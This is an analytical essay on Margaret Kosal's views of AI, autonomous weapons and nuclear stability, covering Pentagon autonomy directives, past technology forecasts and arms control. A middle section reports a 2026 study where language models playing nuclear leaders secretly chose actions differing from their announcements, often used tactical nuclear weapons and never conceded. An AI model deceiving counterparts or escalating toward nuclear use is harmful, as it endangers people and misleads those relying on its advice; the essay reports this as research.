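Kosal wrote in 2020 that all American systems in operation required a "human in the loop" and had narrow uses, such as fixed missile defenses on ships. "Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve each use of force. By that definition her statement is wrong, and ship defenses are the best counterexample. Once the crew switches the US Navy's Phalanx gun to automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. The Aegis combat system on larger warships also has an automatic mode. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew less than a minute to react.

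The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive in force when Kosal wrote, allowed forces to use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons could select and attack targets other than people. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

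Such supervision is usually called "human on the loop", meaning that an operator watches and can stop the weapon. A July 2026 Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions also distinguishes this from "in the loop". Kosal may have used "in the loop" loosely to cover both. The difference matters because a supervised weapon keeps firing unless someone notices a mistake in time. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, and Horowitz partly blames the crews' misplaced confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Kosal was right, though, that the automatic systems had narrow tasks.

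The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons still need senior approval. But the Pentagon widened the exceptions to include weapons that defend a base from a distance or protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new directive does not ban any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

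American plans have since grown beyond fixed ship defenses. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, which might speed up decisions on lethal autonomy (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some in Congress want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

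Governments have been stricter about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that people will control such decisions. These promises don't cover drones that look for another country's missile trucks.

### Johnson, Lonergan and Horowitz

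Of the scholars compared here, Johnson is the most worried. He argues that AI will make existing dangers worse by speeding up war and threatening nuclear forces with conventional weapons. He agrees with Kosal that a capability can be destabilizing even if nobody plans to use it, and adds that it need not work. Kosal says only that an adversary "may hedge". Her wording seems better to me, because governments don't respond to every fear in the same way. One may build more submarines, which is fairly safe, while another may let local commanders launch missiles.

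Lonergan questions the hype about AI transforming deterrence and expects its effects to vary. For example, a program that sorts intelligence reports could prevent a misunderstanding, while an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall could start a war. Kosal's position on autonomy is similar, but Lonergan explains why the question is unresolved.

Horowitz thinks the danger depends on the gap between how well people believe a system works and how well it actually works. Early on, hype leads them to trust it too much and stop looking for errors. After disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore correct warnings. With experience, their trust should come to match its real performance. He also expects governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with AI, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates.

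Kosal's complaint about hype therefore has a nuclear implication that she didn't develop. In the invented crisis, the small power's generals might have taken their 95% figure from the drone manufacturer's advertising. An exaggerated claim could then push them into dangerous precautions, even though the rival's missile-hunting drones would have failed.

In 2026, Horowitz still thought there was too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, so Kosal's word "speculative" remains accurate six years later.

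### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

To test how AI systems behave in an imaginary crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

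On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

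| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because simulated accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

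GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but Payne built them into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Models escalated less in a much larger test. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. A newer version of Claude never chose nuclear use. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. These were single questions, whereas Payne's models played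 against a rival over many turns and could win or lose, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

Payne's experiment bears only slightly on Kosal's claims. She was writing about AI that detects launches, finds missiles or controls drones, and no nuclear power has said it wants a language model to decide on war. The experiment is most relevant to her worry about sudden failures, since simulated accidents produced two of the three all-out wars. But Payne decided in advance that accidents would happen and would always make matters worse, so his results can't show how likely accidents are in real nuclear forces. The results do suggest that a general who asks a language model for advice in a crisis should ask more than once, and should be suspicious if it never recommends a concession.

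## What does Kosal learn from earlier technologies, and how would she govern AI?

Kosal came to AI after years of work on nanotechnology and biological weapons, and in 2019 she also examined 3D printing. She thought predictions that such technologies would transform war or put terrible weapons in more hands often left out the practical steps between an invention and a working weapon. She is similarly skeptical about AI, but still wants rival countries to discuss it early. She expects politics to hinder agreement more than engineering does.

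### A 1995 prediction about nanotechnology

Kosal opens her 2020 article on AI by attributing to unnamed people the claim that military uses of emerging technologies could upset the balance of power even more than nuclear weapons did. She cites a 1995 speech on nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules.

The speaker, retired admiral David Jeremiah, had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He was talking about "molecular manufacturing", a proposed technology in which microscopic machines would build products molecule by molecule. Kosal (2004), in *Is Small Scary?*, quoted him accurately. Stanford's *Nano-tech* reproduces the opening of that article, which also covers Jeremiah's fear that uninformed officials might restrict useful commercial work while people who ignored the rules gained a permanent lead. Opponents of AI regulation often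 argue the same way today.

Ten years later, Kosal's *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014) applied the claim to nanotechnology in general, which includes ordinary products such as sunscreen. In 2019 Kosal and Breedlove extended it to a list of technologies that included AI, and she did much the same in 2020. Each time, Jeremiah's speech was the only source. A reader of the AI article could easily think that someone had made this prediction about AI.

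Kosal also reused her reply. Her 2019 remark that a new class of weapons "remains to be realized" comes almost word for word from the 2014 report, where it concerned only nanotechnology. In 2014, nineteen years after Jeremiah's speech, this was a reasonable point against his forecast. It was much weaker against AI in 2019, because AI had begun to recognize images well only in about 2012.

Nobody is known to have built the machines Jeremiah had in mind, but nanotechnology succeeded in less dramatic ways. By 2014, Kosal reported, companies were using engineered nanoparticles in paints, solar cells and electronics, and factories were making nanomaterials by the ton. The American armed forces kept looking for military uses, and Tate, Espinoza and colleagues found in *Military And National Security Implications Of Nanotechnology* that every branch was doing research. Since then, tiny particles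 of fat have carried the genetic material in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19. AI also runs on a kind of nanotechnology, because chipmakers work at this scale.

But it would have been a mistake to dismiss all such forecasts in the 1990s. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for the next conference in the same series, named two technologies with implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans. One was nanotechnology based on molecular assemblers, which still does not exist. The other was artificial general intelligence, and AI can now do most of what Breedlove and Kosal meant by that term in 2019.

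### Kosal's own forecasts

Kosal's first book, *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense* (2009), grew out of a three-day Pentagon workshop on four scenarios for 2030. She forecast how nanotechnology might improve protective suits, detectors, decontamination and medicine by 2010, 2020 and 2030.

In *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense*, a review of the book, Koblenz (2010) praised Kosal's sober judgment that the threat from nanotechnology was low. But he thought she was too optimistic about defenses, especially in the near term, because much of the science had not left the laboratory. Her examples included a suit that would detect and neutralize a poison. Kosal often points out the gap between the laboratory and the field when others predict new weapons, but she seems to have underestimated it here.

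Koblenz also wanted Kosal to consider how the Pentagon's heavy spending on nanotechnology might look to Russia and China. She later addressed a similar concern when she argued that an adversary may take precautions against AI that nobody plans to use.

In May 2017 Kosal gave a talk on whether biotechnology could produce weapons that affect strategic stability as much as nuclear weapons do. Georgia Tech's *Kosal on Catastrophic Risks of Emerging Tech* (2017) reports her conclusion that traditional biological weapons do not, and that only something different from twentieth-century weapons would. One likely reason is that germs act too slowly and unpredictably to be good for prompt retaliation. Her question is also useful for AI because it separates how many people a weapon could kill from how it affects nuclear powers' calculations. Software that finds missile trucks, for example, kills nobody,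 but it could matter more to stability than a deadly germ.

### 3D printing and weapons of mass destruction

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a computer file. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe argued that such printers could help nuclear weapons spread. They thought that printing would take little technical knowledge and that a government could scatter the work among sites that inspectors would never find.

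Breedlove and Kosal objected in 2019 that Kroenig and Volpe had not explained what such a secret program would look like. They went through what a weapons program needs and asked where a printer would help.

They found it would help very little. A printer makes parts and cannot by itself produce the nuclear material, chemicals or germs that a weapon of mass destruction depends on. The printers of 2019 were also slow, and many could make only small or weak parts. A national laboratory took six weeks to print and assemble a car, which is impressive for a prototype but far too slow for a factory.

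Breedlove and Kosal emphasize tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A printed part comes out rough, so someone has to finish it, join it to other parts and recognize when it is faulty. People do not learn these skills by downloading a file. Breedlove and Kosal therefore reject the assumption that whoever has the technology will soon have a usable weapon.

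A government that wants weapons of mass destruction also has easier options than 3D printing. It can use older, proven methods or buy help, as several governments did from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Printing would require it to master two difficult technologies at once. Breedlove and Kosal conclude that 3D printing poses a "miniscule threat" of helping anyone acquire such weapons.

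This is the paper's best argument about technology. A program fails if any necessary step fails, so making the easy steps easier changes little while the hardest step remains as hard as before. The conclusion depends on what printers could do in 2019. Breedlove and Kosal accept that governments should watch the technology, protect sensitive design files and eventually control exports.

It also doesn't cover simpler weapons. In the same volume, the retired Marine colonel T.X. Hammes argues that new technologies are giving small groups abilities that only major powers used to have. Rebels in Myanmar have since fought with 3D-printed guns, and Ukrainian volunteers have printed parts for drones. Breedlove and Kosal could still be right about weapons of mass destruction, even though Hammes was right about simpler weapons.

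### Invisibility, hypersonic missiles and the offset strategies

Breedlove and Kosal were similarly cautious about metamaterials, which could hide an object by bending light or radar around it. They judged the materials too expensive and fragile to change warfare yet, but thought they might do so in a few decades and wanted work on countermeasures to begin early. They were also unimpressed by the two hypersonic weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. The Kinzhal missile could maneuver, but Russia's older missiles were already nearly impossible to intercept, so they saw little strategic gain. The Avangard glider would have to cope with extreme heat and would slow down as it approached its target. They did overrate the Kinzhal in one respect. They thought it would be extremely difficult for any defense to stop, but Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot system in May 2023.

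The American offset strategies are a more encouraging precedent for military technology. The first depended on a threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which became less believable as the Soviets built their own nuclear arsenal. The second, which used stealth aircraft and precision weapons, worked, but its success wasn't clear until the Gulf War.

Most of the third offset involves autonomy, and it also covers joint operations by crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It would include both a program that spots a cyberattack and a pilot who directs several drones. Breedlove and Kosal add that, beyond new machines, the strategy called for new ways of organizing forces and recruiting talent.

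### Does AI spread in the same way?

Kosal and Breedlove say that tacit knowledge matters in all emerging technologies. But Kosal does not compare AI with 3D printing step by step, so most of the arguments that follow are not hers.

The strongest argument for the comparison is that military AI needs much more than software. An army that downloads a very good model for recognizing vehicles still needs drones, radio links that survive jamming, suitable images and soldiers who know when the model is wrong. Each of these takes money and practice. AI advice also doesn't supply scarce materials, and a terrorist who can use a truck or a rifle may never bother with it. On this view, AI should spread through armed forces about as slowly as earlier technologies did, even if the software improves every month.

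The best case against it starts with how easily software can be copied. A second stealth bomber costs about as much to build as the first, whereas a second copy of a program costs almost nothing and works just as well. Breedlove and Kosal discuss Defense Distributed, an American group that put the design file for a plastic handgun online. The State Department asked the group to take the file down, and a lawsuit followed. The court refused to suspend the rules while the case went on, and the government settled in 2018, although Breedlove and Kosal report that the government won. Copies had been circulating since 2013, and no judgment could have recalled them, just as none could recall an AI model once its developer has released it for download.

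AI may also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. A beginner can show a language model a photograph of a bad weld and get suggestions about what went wrong, which a design file can't provide. This can replace some of the advice beginners used to need from experts, but not manual skill. Breedlove and Kosal had little reason to consider this in 2019.

A forecaster can also go wrong by choosing only comparisons that support one conclusion. Almost any new technology looks overrated if the comparisons are nanotechnology, 3D printing and invisibility cloaks. But experts can underrate a technology too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the United States tested an atomic bomb twelve years later.

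The comparison therefore holds best where AI has to work through physical equipment, as in a fleet of drones that hunts for missile trucks. It is a poor guide to cyberattacks, deepfakes and intelligence analysis, which depend mainly on software. Someone who relied on it would probably underestimate how quickly these uses spread.

### Arms control without guarantees

Kosal's proposals for governing AI are short and general. In 2020 she wrote that there is much to learn from existing arms control institutions, but that their history is "not necessarily predictive". Any new international arrangement would have to involve several fields of expertise, suit a world with more than two major powers, and take account of private funders and multinational companies.

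Companies matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, which governments developed and owned from the start. Yet Breedlove and Kosal wrote in 2019 that the science behind new technologies was unlikely to come from industry. AI was already an exception, because researchers at Google had published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Kosal does not say what an agreement should require of companies, which might include reporting sales or letting inspectors test their systems.

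Breedlove and Kosal have modest expectations of treaties. "Weapons treaties were never an ironclad guarantee", they write, noting that several governments have broken the taboo on chemical weapons. They value treaties mainly because negotiators get to know each other and become less uncertain about the other side's intentions. They also want governments to think about rules while planning new weapons, not only after deploying them.

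Peter Zwack makes a similar point in his essay alongside Kosal's 2020 article. American and Russian diplomats, scientists and officers used to meet almost daily to carry out arms control agreements, and they lost those contacts as the agreements ended. But such contacts have limits. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Soviet diplomats' meetings with their Western colleagues did not reveal the program, and the treaty had no inspections that might have.

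Kosal calls verification, the work of checking whether countries keep their promises, a technical as well as a diplomatic problem. She gives no example for AI, but armed drones could be one. Inspectors can count missile silos, and a new silo takes months to dig. But a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch from one to the other with a software update after an inspection.

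She nevertheless considers the main obstacles political. These are hard to separate from the problem of verification, since a government that can't check on its rival has a good political reason not to sign an agreement. But politics does come first in the sense that inspectors can't visit a weapons laboratory until its government lets them in.

Kosal (2026) also raises verification in *Emerging Technologies and New Voices in Nuclear Debates*. Despite its title, this short article is about nuclear energy and does not discuss AI. *PS: Political Science & Politics* published it online on January 7, 2026, but Kosal apparently wrote it about a year earlier, since she calls Jill Hruby the outgoing head of the agency that runs the American nuclear stockpile, a post Hruby left in January 2025.

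Kosal points out that engineers often design advanced reactors to make the nuclear material inside hard to reach. This makes theft harder, but in some designs inspectors also find it harder to account for the material. She concludes that even "proliferation resistant" reactors may need inspections, and asks how fusion power would fit into existing controls. She also wants more women and minorities in the field. Women made up 24% of the world's nuclear workforce in 2019 and 17% of American nuclear engineers.

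The article shows that Kosal still wants more people who understand both engineering and policy, though it adds nothing to her views on AI. In 2020 she wrote that neither active researchers nor traditional diplomats are usually the best people to explain science to governments.

### Moscow and Singapore

Kosal thinks Track II diplomacy has been underused since the Cold War, when informal meetings between American and Soviet physicists were, in her word, "legendary". Experts who don't speak for their governments can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. For example, an American expert could ask a Russian expert which movements of a drone fleet would look like preparation for a nuclear attack. An official who asked the same question might seem to be making an offer or a threat.

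She took part in such a meeting in Moscow on December 10 and 11, 2019. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, organized it with the PIR Center. Georgia Tech (2019) called it the first meeting of a new dialogue among a small group of experts on reducing nuclear risks. Kosal spoke about how swarms, deepfakes and other uses of AI could increase those risks, and warned against hype. The Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction supported the event through the same program that had helped pay for her 2014 study of nanotechnology. Informal talks are not always independent of governments, and Kosal describes the participants as acting in line with their countries' foreign policy goals.

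In early February 2020, Kosal spoke in Singapore about AI and the governance of nuclear weapons at a meeting of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which brings together scholars and officials from 21 countries, including China (Georgia Tech, *Margaret Kosal Speaks on the Impact of AI on Nuclear Governance*, 2020). The Moscow talks suited a problem between two nuclear powers. The council has less room for frank discussion of one country's forces, but it includes more of the countries that make or buy AI, and it sends recommendations to intergovernmental bodies.

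Georgia Tech reports no result from either meeting, and one would be hard to measure. The PIR Center's director, Vladimir Orlov, praised Kosal for not rushing to conclusions and recommendations. Her caution was sensible when so little was certain, but it left officials with few proposals to adopt or reject.

### Talks since 2020

It is unclear whether the Moscow dialogue outlasted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The American and Russian governments had restarted their own talks on strategic stability in 2021, but those stopped after the invasion. New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It is now hard to imagine the two countries jointly running a program for Indian and Pakistani scientists to reduce the risk of nanotechnology or synthetic biology being misused, as Breedlove and Kosal suggested in 2019.

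The PIR Center still works on military AI. PIR Center (2026) describes a seminar it held in April with a Moscow university and names no American partner. The main speaker was Vadim Kozyulin, who had reviewed Kosal's article before the center published it in 2020. He said that lethal autonomous weapons could not be banned, that people must answer for what these weapons do, and that international discussion had stagnated somewhat. He still hoped that the United Nations convention on inhumane weapons could become the best forum for that discussion.

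Other governments have continued to negotiate, mostly on non-binding commitments. In 2023 the United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against.

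At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The declaration was not binding and required no inspections, so the difficulty of verifying software can't be the main reason they refused. This supports Kosal's view that the obstacles are mainly political.
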